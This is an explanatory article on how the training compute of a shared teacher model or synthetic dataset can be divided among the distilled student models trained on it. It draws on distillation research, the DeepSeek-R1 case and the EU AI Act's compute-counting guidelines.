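# Dividing the compute of a shared teacher model or synthetic dataset among the models trained on it

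## What is shared when one teacher or dataset trains many models

Knowledge distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher is usually larger and more capable, and the student is usually cheaper to run. One teacher often serves several students. For example, Meta distilled the small and middle sizes of its Llama 4 family from a larger model, Behemoth, according to an essay by the research organisation Epoch AI and staff of Google DeepMind.

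The computation that produces a teacher happens once, however many students are trained on it. Anyone calculating how much computation went into one student must therefore decide whether to count all, some or none of the teacher's and, if some, how to calculate the share. That decision depends on what the teacher's computation consists of and how much of it more than one student can use.

### Counting the computation

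A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It computes with parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The unit of work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers in a computer. Two rules of thumb tie these together:

- training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens
- generation compute ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

*CWM* (2025), the technical paper of a code-writing model, derives the number of operations needed per token. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token from the text so far, and each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Generating text requires only this pass. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change. It takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, because the computer needs gradients (directions of change) for the inputs of each layer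 as well as for its weights. Training therefore takes about six operations per weight per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass.

Both estimates come from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and both omit the compute used to relate each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. The omission matters little when the model is wide relative to its context length, but matters more otherwise. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) fitted a correction instead of using the factor of two for their experiments, which involved small models and long contexts. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of its model database, makes two further adjustments. It counts every pass a developer makes over the same data, and it includes only the active parameters of a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its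 parameters on any one token.

### Learning from probabilities and learning from text

At every position in a text, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts these logits into probabilities that sum to one. In ordinary training, the target distribution gives probability one to the token that came next and zero to all others. Distillation on logits replaces this target with the teacher's distribution. If p(a) is the teacher's probability for token a and q(a) is the student's, training lowers −Σ p(a) log q(a), which is smallest when the two distributions agree. The student therefore also learns the probabilities the teacher assigns to tokens that did not come next.

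The alternative is to have the teacher generate text and then train the student on it in the ordinary way. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) treats the two methods as variants of one family, since in both the student learns from material the teacher wrote. Both also use roughly the same amount of teacher compute, which is one forward pass, or 2 FLOP per parameter, for each token.

Text and logits differ in how easily a developer can store and reuse them. Text is compact, and any student can train on it. With the vocabulary of 50,257 tokens used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* and two bytes per score, a full record of the logits for one trillion tokens would fill about 100 petabytes, though a developer can save space by storing only the highest scores at each position. Logits also match up directly only when the teacher and student share a vocabulary. *Rethinking Offline On-Policy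 Distillation* (2026) meets this condition by pairing one student with two teachers that share its vocabulary and token numbering. A student with a different vocabulary would need the logits translated first.

### Which parts several students can use

Busbridge and colleagues write the cost of distilling one student as a sum of three terms. With the rules of thumb above, it becomes:

6 × student parameters × student tokens
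+ 2 × teacher parameters × student tokens
+ 6 × teacher parameters × teacher tokens

The first term is the student's own compute, the FLOP used to update its parameters. The second is generation compute, the FLOP the teacher uses to produce outputs for students. When the outputs are text, this term can be larger than the formula gives, because developers often generate more than they keep, and the discarded outputs take as much compute per token as the rest. The third is teacher training compute. Busbridge and colleagues multiply each of the last two terms by a factor that can take any value from zero to one. In all four scenarios they study, however, each factor is either zero, which leaves the compute out, or one, which assigns all of it to the student. Dividing the teacher's compute among several students requires defensible values between zero and one.

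A student's own compute does not need to be divided, because updating one student's parameters does nothing for another's. Teacher training compute is shared, because every student depends on the same trained teacher parameters. The shared pool consists of teacher training compute and any generation compute that serves more than one student.

How much generation compute belongs in that pool depends on how the developer collects the outputs. The pool includes the compute for text the teacher wrote in advance and for logits computed over a fixed body of text. The main exception is on-policy distillation, in which the student writes text, the teacher assigns probabilities to the student's tokens, the developer updates the student, and the loop repeats. *EasyOPD* (2026), which presents software for this loop, explains that a student trained only on other models' text never encounters the situations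 its own errors create. But the teacher's scores apply only to what one student wrote at one point in its training. A second student would write different text, which the teacher would have to score separately.

Two methods from 2026 compute the teacher's scores in advance instead of during training, but the scores are still largely tied to one student. In *Lightning OPD*, Wu, Han and Cai (2026) first fine-tuned a student on the teacher's text, sampled outputs from the result, and had the teacher score them once. They then trained the student on the stored scores. For a student with 8 billion parameters, this cut compute from 120 to 30 GPU hours at comparable accuracy, provided that the same teacher wrote the fine-tuning text and did the scoring. In *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) sampled directly from the untrained student and did better than the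 standard loop on 14 of 17 teacher–student pairs. Both methods score one student's own outputs, and this matters, since accuracy fell on the two pairs where Zhao and colleagues replaced those outputs with the teacher's and changed nothing else. Reusing scores looks safest across training runs that start from the same saved state of the same student, as the runs compared under each teacher do in *Rethinking Offline On-Policy Distillation*.

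Text tailored to one student is a less clear-cut case. In *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025) generated such text in rounds. Each round, they picked 1,000 examples, had a teacher write new questions and answers modelled on them, and retrained the student on everything collected so far. The best-performing variants picked the examples on which the student was least certain. Generating data in rounds produced better students than a dataset written in advance with the same teacher budget. The result is ordinary text, so a developer could also train another student on it, but that student may not get the benefit of the tailoring, which was the reason for generating the text this way.

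### The DeepSeek-R1 sample set

In a well-documented case, the Chinese company DeepSeek used one dataset to distill its reasoning model R1 into several smaller models, which it released with R1 in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) states that the aim was to broaden access to powerful AI while using less energy.

The dataset has about 800,000 samples. Roughly 600,000 are worked answers to reasoning problems. DeepSeek sampled several responses to each problem and kept only the correct ones. The other 200,000 cover tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions, and DeepSeek reused some of them from the training data of an earlier model, V3. At an average of about 5,400 tokens per sample, the dataset totals about 4.3 billion tokens. DeepSeek fine-tuned six existing models on it, with two to three passes each. Four were from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family (1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters)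 and two from Meta's Llama 3 family (8 and 70 billion). By the training formula, this fine-tuning took between 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for the smallest model and 5 × 10²¹ for the largest. Alibaba and Meta had already used far more compute to train the models DeepSeek started from.

Most of the teacher's compute went into training its base model, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active per token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* estimates this at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and adds 6 × 10²³ for the first phase of reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by trial and reward. The second figure is almost certainly too high, because it is based on a guess of 1,024 questions per training step with 64 answers each, whereas the updated DeepSeek paper reports 32 questions with 16 answers each, over 10,400 steps. If an answer averaged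 10,000 tokens, Epoch AI's method would give a figure closer to 2 × 10²² FLOP. Generating the samples that were kept took only about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP by the simple formula, not counting the rejected answers.

The case also shows that it can be hard to decide which models and computation belong in a shared pool. The reasoning samples came from an intermediate version of R1, and DeepSeek then used the same set to train R1 itself, so seven models were trained on the dataset, including the one known as the teacher. DeepSeek also reports that the web pages used to train the base model contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models. In this sense, R1 also depends on some of the computation behind those models, and nobody has a record of how much.

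### Why anyone wants a figure for each model

One reason is legal. The European Union's AI Act attaches additional duties to general-purpose models above a compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) address which compute to count. Legislators use compute as a rough proxy for capability. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* examines this practice at length for the EU. Epoch AI and its Google DeepMind co-writers point out that compute is attractive as a measure because developers roughly know the number before training starts, auditors can check it afterwards, and it can be compared between companies. A threshold count is a figure used to decide whether a legal duty applies to a model.

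The same issue arises when costs are reported in money. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* gives the cost of training R1 as $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the base model. Both figures are correct for what they cover, though they differ by a factor of twenty. The cost of R1 depends on how much of the base model's cost is counted toward it, since that spending also produced V3.

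Energy reporting is similar. Epoch AI's database estimates the power each training run drew by multiplying the number of chips by the power per chip and by allowances for servers and cooling. Multiplying that power by the length of the run gives the energy used. These figures may be added across a company's models or a whole sector, and if each student's figure includes the full energy of a shared teacher, the sum counts the teacher several times. An inventory count is a compute, energy or cost figure meant to be added up in this way.

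### A teacher with three students

In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a teacher with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. All parameters are active on every token, so training the teacher takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The teacher then generates 5 trillion tokens, which takes 2 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10¹² = 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer keeps the best 1 trillion tokens, so the generation compute per kept token is five times the compute needed to generate one token. The shared pool is the sum of the training and generation compute, 10²⁵ FLOP.

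Three students train on the kept text, mixed with a much larger amount of ordinary text produced without the teacher. A student's draw is the number of tokens of teacher output it trains on, counting each token once.

| Student | Parameters | Training tokens in all | Own compute (FLOP) | Draw (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 billion | 10 trillion | 1.8 × 10²³ | 200 billion |
| B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 300 billion |
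| C | 30 billion | 20 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 1,000 billion |

Teacher text makes up 2 percent of the training tokens for A and B each, and 5 percent for C. B trains on all of the teacher tokens that A uses, and C trains on all of those that B uses. All three students therefore share 200 billion teacher tokens, B and C share another 100 billion, and only C uses the remaining 700 billion. Adding up the teacher tokens used by each student gives 1.5 trillion, although only 1 trillion distinct tokens exist.

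The students' own compute totals 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and adding the pool brings the total to 1.45 × 10²⁵. Suppose a legal duty begins at 10²⁵ FLOP for any single model. The teacher is just below that threshold, and each student's own compute is well below it. The pool alone equals the threshold, so whether the duty applies to a student depends on how much of the pool is counted toward that student's total. C reaches the threshold with 64 percent of the pool, B with 92.8 percent, and A with 98.2 percent.

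## How large the shared part is, and when sharing pays

In the hypothetical case, the shared pool of 10²⁵ FLOP is more than twice the three students' own compute combined. In real projects, generating the data can take a fifth of the project's compute or several times what one student needs, and training the teacher can take hundreds of times as much. The division rule barely changes a student's figure when the shared pool is relatively small, but determines nearly all of it when the pool is very large.

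### Generation compute

By the rules of thumb, training on a token takes three times as much compute per parameter as writing one. For a student that trains once on every generated token, the ratio of generation compute to own compute is:

teacher parameters ÷ (3 × student parameters)

Discarded outputs raise this ratio. Repeated passes over the same tokens lower it, and so does mixing in ordinary text.

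Epoch AI estimates that generating the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 with a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, took about 25 percent of phi-4's pretraining compute. Epoch AI calls phi-4 a relatively extreme example, because synthetic text made up an unusually large part of its training data. But the estimate covers only generation, and including any part of GPT-4o's training would raise it.

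*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports measurements in the same range. It uses a generator model to produce extra training text from a limited stock of human-written text. Training and running the generator took 26.7 percent of all chip time when the student model had 400 million parameters and 19.2 percent when it had 1.1 billion.

When a small student trains only on synthetic data, generating the data can take more compute than training the student. *It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a dataset of almost 80 billion tokens that the company PleIAs and its academic partners generated from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. Producing the final dataset took 6,145 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips, or about 4.4 × 10²¹ FLOP if the chips ran at 20 percent of their peak speed. The developers trained four models on SYNTH and assigned each a quarter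 of the generation compute, or 1,536 GPU-hours. Training the model with 594 million parameters took 843 GPU-hours. The smallest model, with 56 million parameters, trained for about 11 hours on 16 chips, or roughly 176 GPU-hours, so its share of the generation compute was almost nine times its own training compute.

The figure of 1,536 GPU-hours per student depends on what the developers included in the shared compute and how many students they counted. All generation for the project, including experiments, took 10,804 GPU-hours, or 2,701 for each of four students. Neither that total nor the final dataset's compute includes the 133 million tokens that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote to prepare the generators. The developers also retrained the 594-million-parameter model on a copy of SYNTH without its reasoning steps, to see what those steps contributed. If that run counts as a fifth student,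 each student's share of the final dataset's compute falls to 1,229 GPU-hours.

The model PleIAs trained on SYNTH scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tasks and 11 to 14 points higher on open-ended ones than models with the same architecture trained on Wikipedia text or educational PDFs. It used 2,379 GPU-hours, including its share of the compute for generating SYNTH, while the Wikipedia and PDF models used 945 and 1,019 respectively. All three trained on about the same number of tokens, so sharing SYNTH among even a very large number of students would only bring the compute per student down to roughly the level of the alternatives.

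The size of the generator has a large effect on the pool. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, compared the cost of their own dataset, FinePhrase, with that of three earlier ones:

| Dataset | Generator | Tokens | H100 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmopedia | Mixtral 8x7B | 25 billion | over 10,000 |
| SYNTH | fine-tuned models | 80 billion | 4,000 |
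| REWIRE | Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 400 billion | about 352,000 |
| FinePhrase | SmolLM2, 1.7 billion parameters | 486 billion | about 14,700 |

The figure for SYNTH is lower than the 6,145 GPU-hours its developers later reported. REWIRE and FinePhrase both consist of rewritten web text, but REWIRE took 24 times as much compute to generate, despite having fewer tokens. By the formula above, training a 1.7-billion-parameter student once on all of REWIRE would take about a fourteenth of the compute used to generate the dataset. The same training on FinePhrase would take three times the compute used to generate it.

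Niklaus and colleagues also found little benefit from larger generators. When they trained 6.2-billion-parameter students on rewritten text, the average benchmark score was 16.85 with a 1-billion-parameter generator, 17.06 with a 12-billion-parameter one and 16.69 with a 27-billion-parameter one. But one elaborate rewriting prompt worked better with a 4-billion-parameter generator than with a smaller one. These results concern rewriting, where the source text supplies the facts, so they do not show that a small model could have written DeepSeek-R1's worked answers.

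### Teacher training compute

Training a teacher can take far more compute than generating data with it or training the student. An early example is DistilBERT, a smaller version of Google's language model BERT. Epoch AI reports that DistilBERT kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities and took 3 percent of its training compute, so training the teacher took about 33 times as much compute as training the student. In the DeepSeek case, training the base model took some 600 times as much compute as fine-tuning even the largest student.

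Ratios like these arise when a developer builds a teacher for its own sake and distills it afterwards. Whether a developer without a teacher should train one depends on how many students will use it.

### When a teacher is worth training

Busbridge and colleagues studied this choice with models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, trained on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. In one set of runs, they distilled six teachers into students of various sizes under four compute budgets. In another, they held the student fixed and varied the teacher. They judged each model by its cross-entropy, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the tokens that actually come next.

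A formula fitted to these runs predicts a student's cross-entropy to within about 1 percent from the student's size, its number of training tokens and the teacher's cross-entropy. The teacher's size and training data matter only through their effect on the teacher's cross-entropy. A better teacher usually helps, but past a certain point the student can no longer imitate the teacher well, and its own results get worse.

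The formula let Busbridge and colleagues search for the best student of a given size under a given compute budget. They ran the search for each of their four scenarios, which differ in the teacher costs that the cost formula counts:

| Scenario | Logit factor | Teacher training factor | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | 0 | 0 | The teacher's costs no longer count |
| Teacher inference | 1 | 0 | The teacher exists or has another use, but must still produce logits |
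| Teacher pretraining | 0 | 1 | The teacher needs training, and many students reuse its stored logits |
| Teacher pretraining and inference | 1 | 1 | The developer trains a teacher for one student |

If the budget has to cover teacher training, ordinary training produces a better student than distillation, except at very large budgets, where the two give similar results. Busbridge and colleagues consider this unsurprising, since otherwise training a teacher first would beat training directly on the data with the same compute. If the budget excludes teacher training, distillation does better until ordinary training catches up, which takes a larger budget for larger students. In their conference slides, Busbridge and colleagues report that their best distillation recipes are up to three times as efficient as ordinary training.

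A developer who wants one student and has no teacher should therefore train the student directly. Distillation can be the better choice if a teacher already exists, will also serve users, or will train a family of students. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds similar savings from looser evidence. It suggests that companies training on the outputs of stronger models may need several times less compute for broadly similar capabilities, with much larger savings on some narrow benchmarks.

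In the scenario where one student bears every cost, the best split of the budget varies greatly:

| Student size | Total budget | Best use of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| up to about 3 billion parameters | up to about 10²¹ FLOP | mostly teacher training |
| up to about 3 billion parameters | 10²⁵ FLOP or more | about half each for student training and logits, little for teacher training |
| 10 billion parameters or more | up to about 10²¹ FLOP | mostly student training |
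| 10 billion parameters or more | 10²⁵ FLOP or more | about a third each for student training, logits and teacher training |

The rows for 10²⁵ FLOP extrapolate far beyond the experiments, but they suggest that when a developer designs a teacher for one student, training the teacher doesn't have to take far more compute than everything else, the way it does in the DeepSeek case.

The best teacher also depends on which compute is counted. If only the compute used to produce the logits counts, the best teacher is a small model trained on as much data as possible, because a small model takes less compute to run. If only the teacher's training compute counts, the best teacher has the balance of size and data that is most efficient in ordinary training. A division rule with legal or financial consequences could therefore influence which teachers developers build and how they report them.

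Busbridge and colleagues tested only distillation on logits. They expect their broader findings to hold for students trained on teacher-written text, the method used for the DeepSeek-R1 students, but did not test this.

### Charging each student an equal part

A teacher training factor of zero suits a teacher with a very large number of students. With only a few students, it leaves most of the teacher's compute out of every student's figure, while a factor of one counts all of it once per student. The formula also permits a factor of 1/n, where n is the number of students, which divides the teacher's training compute equally among them. The logit factor can also be 1/n when all n students use the same stored outputs. These uses of 1/n are inferred from the formula, and Busbridge and colleagues do not propose them as a rule.

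In the hypothetical case, n is three. Each student's share is 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of teacher training and about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP of generation, for a total of 3.33 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Student | Own compute (FLOP) | Equal part of the pool (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) | Pool's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8 × 10²³ | 3.33 × 10²⁴ | 3.51 × 10²⁴ | 95% |
| B | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3.33 × 10²⁴ | 4.05 × 10²⁴ | 82% |
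| C | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 3.33 × 10²⁴ | 6.93 × 10²⁴ | 48% |

No student reaches the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. If C were the only student, its total would include the whole pool and reach 1.36 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Adding a second student, however small, would lower that total to 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP without any change to C itself. The result also depends on the number of students, n, which a developer may not know when the first student is finished. Amortization schedules address that problem.

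The same reasoning shows when the shared expense pays for itself. Distillation uses less compute overall once the savings on all students together exceed the pool. If every student saves the same amount, the break-even number is:

shared compute ÷ compute saved per student

Suppose a student needs 10²⁴ FLOP with distillation, and ordinary training would need 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to match it, the threefold gain at the top of Apple's range. Each student then saves 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a pool of 10²⁵ FLOP breaks even at five students. If each student saves only 10²⁴ FLOP, the pool breaks even at ten.

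### Break-even numbers from measured energy

Lambert and Luccioni (2026), in *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs*, applied the same formula to measured energy. Their teacher and students were all open OLMo 2 models: the teacher had 32 billion parameters, and the students had 1, 7 and 13 billion. They fine-tuned each student in three ways: on the original answers in a dataset, on the teacher's stored logits, and on answers written by the teacher. The tasks covered instruction following, mathematics and programming. Every run used one H100 chip, whose power draw they recorded twice a second, and training stopped when the student no longer improved on held-out data.

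Computing and storing the logits took 11.0 kilowatt-hours (kWh), and generating the answers took 10.6. These amounts were the same for every student size. The energy for training the student rose steeply with size:

| Student | Training on original answers (kWh) | Training on logits (kWh) | Training on teacher's answers (kWh) | Break-even, logits | Break-even, teacher's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
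| 1 billion | 6.30 | 5.20 | 5.35 | 10.0 | 11.2 |
| 7 billion | 18.45 | 16.35 | 16.60 | 5.2 | 5.7 |
| 13 billion | 33.15 | 30.05 | 28.65 | 3.5 | 2.4 |

The teacher's work took almost two thirds of the total energy in a distillation run for the smallest student, and about a quarter for the largest. The distilled students needed less training energy because they stopped improving after fewer steps. The saving was only about 1 kWh for the smallest student, so it takes ten or more such students to save as much energy as the teacher's work used.

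The break-even numbers for the larger students are less meaningful, because distillation made those students worse. Lambert and Luccioni scored each student by its average fraction of the teacher's results on five benchmarks. For the smallest student, with 1 billion parameters, all three methods scored between 0.69 and 0.71, so only its figures compare models of similar quality. With 13 billion parameters, ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.99, compared with 0.82 for logits and 0.85 for the teacher's answers. A developer who trained four students of that size on shared logits would save a little energy but get weaker models than ordinary fine-tuning would produce.

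The study leaves out the energy used to train the teacher. That is reasonable for a developer who downloads an existing model, but including even a small part of that energy would sharply raise the number of students needed to break even. Each student with 1 billion parameters saves 1.1 kWh, so every 1,000 kWh added to the shared total would require about 900 more of them.

Each student in the formula is a training run, and a developer may never release most of them. Lambert and Luccioni include repeated runs with different settings or random starting points. A developer who tries ten settings on one set of stored logits and releases only the best model therefore reaches break-even for the smallest size. Anyone dividing the shared compute would have to decide whether to split it among all ten runs or assign it all to the released model.

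The measurements also show that dividing the teacher's energy equally can assign a student more energy than it saves, even when the group saves energy overall. If a developer trains two students of each size on the same logits, the six together save 12.6 kWh, which is more than the 11.0 kWh the teacher used. Each student's equal part of the teacher's energy is 1.83 kWh. The students with 7 and 13 billion parameters save more than that, but those with 1 billion save only 1.10 kWh each, so they are counted as using more energy than they would have without the teacher. With only one student of each size, the savings total 6.3 kWh, and the group as a whole uses more energy than it would have without the teacher.

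Replacing a larger model with a small distilled student could also save enough energy in operation to offset the energy used by the teacher. In these tests, the student with 1 billion parameters used 0.27 joules per token, and the one with 7 billion used 0.68. But the distilled small student scored 0.70 and the ordinary larger one scored 0.90, so the small one was not an equal substitute.

### When a method without a shared dataset costs less

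A reusable dataset can spread its cost over many students and still be the more expensive choice. An experiment in Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, from the AI company of that name, compares such a dataset with on-policy distillation, where the teacher scores the student's own text. The student was a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on answers to 400,000 problems from a public dataset, it scored 60 percent on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems. The company then compared two ways of raising the score to 70 percent:

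| Method | Teacher compute (FLOP) | Student compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| More teacher-written answers, about 2 million problems in all | 3.4 × 10²¹ | 1.5 × 10²¹ |
| On-policy distillation | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ | 8.2 × 10¹⁹ |

The first row is an extrapolation from smaller runs. By these figures, on-policy distillation needs about 30 times less compute if the student's total includes all the compute used to generate the additional answers, and 9 times less if it includes none. Dividing that compute equally makes the advantage about 16 times with three students and 11 times with ten. The choice of division changes the size of the advantage by a factor of three, but on-policy distillation needs less compute in every case, even though no other student can reuse its teacher scores.

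However, the on-policy run started from a student already trained on the public dataset. Thinking Machines puts the teacher compute used to generate those first 400,000 answers at 8.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about five times as much as the whole on-policy run. Whether to count that compute in the student's total again depends on how the compute for a shared dataset is divided among the models trained on it.

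## Existing counting rules and shared inputs

None of the main rules for counting training compute divides the compute of a shared teacher or dataset among the models trained on it (its students). Each rule determines what compute counts toward a single model. The compute of a shared input may therefore count in full toward every student, in part, or toward none. The most detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which do not specify how much of a shared dataset's compute a student must count.

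### What the Commission counts

The Commission uses two compute thresholds, each with its own counting rule. It normally considers a model general-purpose if training took more than 10²³ FLOP and the model can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. For this test, the provider (the company that puts the model on the market) counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. All three students in the hypothetical case exceed 10²³ FLOP with their own compute, so the shared pool does not affect the result of this test.

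The threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP applies to cumulative training compute. Above it, the AI Act presumes that a model matches the most advanced ones, and its provider must assess risks and report serious incidents. As a general rule, providers should "account for all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". The annex to the guidelines then deals with particular inputs:

| Compute used for | Counts toward the student's cumulative total? |
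|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including discarded outputs | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | No |
| Training a parent model used in distillation | No |
| Training weights that the student takes over from another model | Yes |
| Training a reward model, which scores outputs during reinforcement learning | No |
| Failed experiments in data generation | No |

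The Commission calls a teacher a "parent model". The annex does not mention the compute a teacher uses to produce logits. The general rule seems to cover it, because logits contribute to the student's capabilities and the exemption applies only to training the parent.

Discarded outputs and failed experiments can be hard to tell apart. In the SYNTH project, the final dataset accounted for only slightly more than half of the generation compute. If such a dataset were private, its developers would have to count the rejected texts from the final run but could leave out earlier trials from which they learned only what to avoid.

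### One student's part of a private dataset

The European Commission explains why discarded outputs count with the example of a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The developer counts the compute for all 100 because they were all needed to obtain the 10. The example involves only one model, whereas in the hypothetical case three students train on different amounts of the kept text.

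Student A trains on a fifth of the kept text. If A's total includes only the compute used to generate that fifth, plus a proportionate share of the compute spent on discarded text, it is 1.8 × 10²³ + 2 × 10²³ = 3.8 × 10²³ FLOP. If it includes all the generation compute, it is 1.18 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times as much. B's corresponding totals are 1.02 × 10²⁴ and 1.72 × 10²⁴ FLOP. C trains on all the kept text, so its total is 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP either way.

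The wording of the annex supports the lower figures, since it refers to generating the data on which the model is trained. But the reasoning in the 100-sample example can support the higher ones. Suppose the developer ranks the kept text by quality and gives A the best fifth. The teacher had to generate all 5 trillion tokens for the developer to find A's 200 billion, just as it had to generate 100 samples to find the best 10. If A instead receives only the mathematical text, and that text makes up a fifth of the total, the lower figure makes more sense because the rest of the generation contributed nothing to A's data.

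Under both readings, A's total stays the same however many other students use its tokens. The teacher used only 10²⁴ FLOP for generation, but the three lower totals together include 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of generation compute and the three higher ones include 3 × 10²⁴. This overcounting matters only if someone adds the totals together.

Providers may use any estimation method they judge accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. This tolerance is meant for uncertain measurements and is too small to cover the gap between the two readings, which differ by a factor of 3.1 for A and 1.7 for B.

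In this case, the choice has no legal effect because no student reaches 10²⁵ FLOP under either reading. The teacher also stays below the threshold, at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because writing text for other models does not improve the teacher. A developer can therefore use 1.45 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total and produce four models, all below the threshold.

The synthetic datasets with published figures are also small compared with the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. REWIRE, the most compute-intensive of the four compared earlier, took about 5.6 × 10²² FLOP by the generation formula, or roughly half a percent of the threshold. How its compute is divided could affect whether a model crosses the threshold only if that model is already very close to it.

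### Why some summaries include the teacher's training

Some legal summaries describe the rule on distillation differently. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a note from the law firm DLA Piper, states that the count for a distilled or quantized model must include the compute used to create the original. A quantized model is a copy that stores its weights as less precise numbers.

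For distillation, this conflicts with the final guidelines, which explicitly exempt the parent's training. The conflict does not seem to come from an earlier draft, since the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines* (April 2025) covers synthetic data and merged models in its section on counting compute but does not mention distillation.

A more likely cause is a passage in the final text on a model's lifecycle. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, and it lists distillation among the techniques that make a model's boundaries hard to draw. A distilled student may therefore share its teacher's legal status even though its own compute count excludes the teacher's training. This seems less likely for A, B and C, since each had its own large pre-training run.

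DLA Piper's description fits quantized models, because they keep the original's weights. It could also fit some distilled students. A developer can start a smaller model from some of the teacher's weights and then train it on the teacher's outputs. The rule on weights taken from another model would then appear to require counting the teacher's training compute, despite the exemption for parent models.

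If A had started this way and its other figures were unchanged, its total would be 9.38 × 10²⁴ FLOP with a fifth of the generation compute and 1.018 × 10²⁵ with all of it. Whether A crossed the threshold would then depend on how much of the shared dataset's generation compute counted toward its total.

A separate rule applies when one company modifies another's model, as DeepSeek did when it fine-tuned six models from Alibaba and Meta. The European Commission generally considers the second company the provider of the modified model only if the modification takes more than a third of the original's training compute. One of its worked examples is a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 18 trillion tokens, which took about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, so the threshold is about 5.5 × 10²² FLOP. DeepSeek's fine-tuning of a model this size took 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Even with the entire 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP used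 to generate the kept samples added, the total would be less than 1 percent of the threshold.

### From the draft to the rules in force

The AI Office's draft counted the compute used to generate all synthetic data, public or private. Because a provider who obtained data from someone else might not know how much compute went into it or how many outputs had been rejected, the provider could use a reasonable estimate and document the method. The final guidelines exempt public synthetic data, which may be indistinguishable from other public material. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, lists this exemption and the 30 percent margin among the changes. The exemption affects the three students only if the developer publishes the teacher's text. If it does, each student's total falls to its own compute under the final rules, but not under the draft.

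The Commission approved the guidelines on 18 July 2025. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). Fines can reach 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

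The EU also amended the AI Act in 2026. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, explains that the amendment responded to problems such as missing technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight. Neither problem concerns how compute is counted. The Commission can also adjust the 10²⁵ threshold without a new act of Parliament. Experts who advised its Joint Research Centre recommended raising it to 10²⁶, which none of the three students would reach even if its total included the entire pool.

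### Counting what other models cannot reuse

The same experts proposed a different way to decide what counts. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, ask two questions about any computation:

1. Does it directly update the final model's parameters?
2. Does it create inputs specific to the model that depend on the model's current state?

The compute counts if the answer to either question is yes. The aim is to include work done for one model and leave out resources that other developers could use just as well.

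AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, shows why the second question is needed. Choosing a move by searching through possible continuations took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, while training on that move took about 10¹¹. Counting only parameter updates would miss more than 99 percent of the compute. Erben and colleagues count the search compute because the positions reflected the program's ability at that moment and would have been much less useful for training another model.

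The second example is Tülu, a language model with 405 billion parameters. Its developers collected answers from several models, had another model grade them, and paired better answers with worse ones. Other developers could reuse those pairs, so the compute used to produce them does not count. Training on the pairs also required the probabilities that an earlier version of Tülu assigned to each answer. Those probabilities are useful only for training Tülu, so computing them does count. Computing them and training on the pairs took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 0.001% of the 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train the original model.

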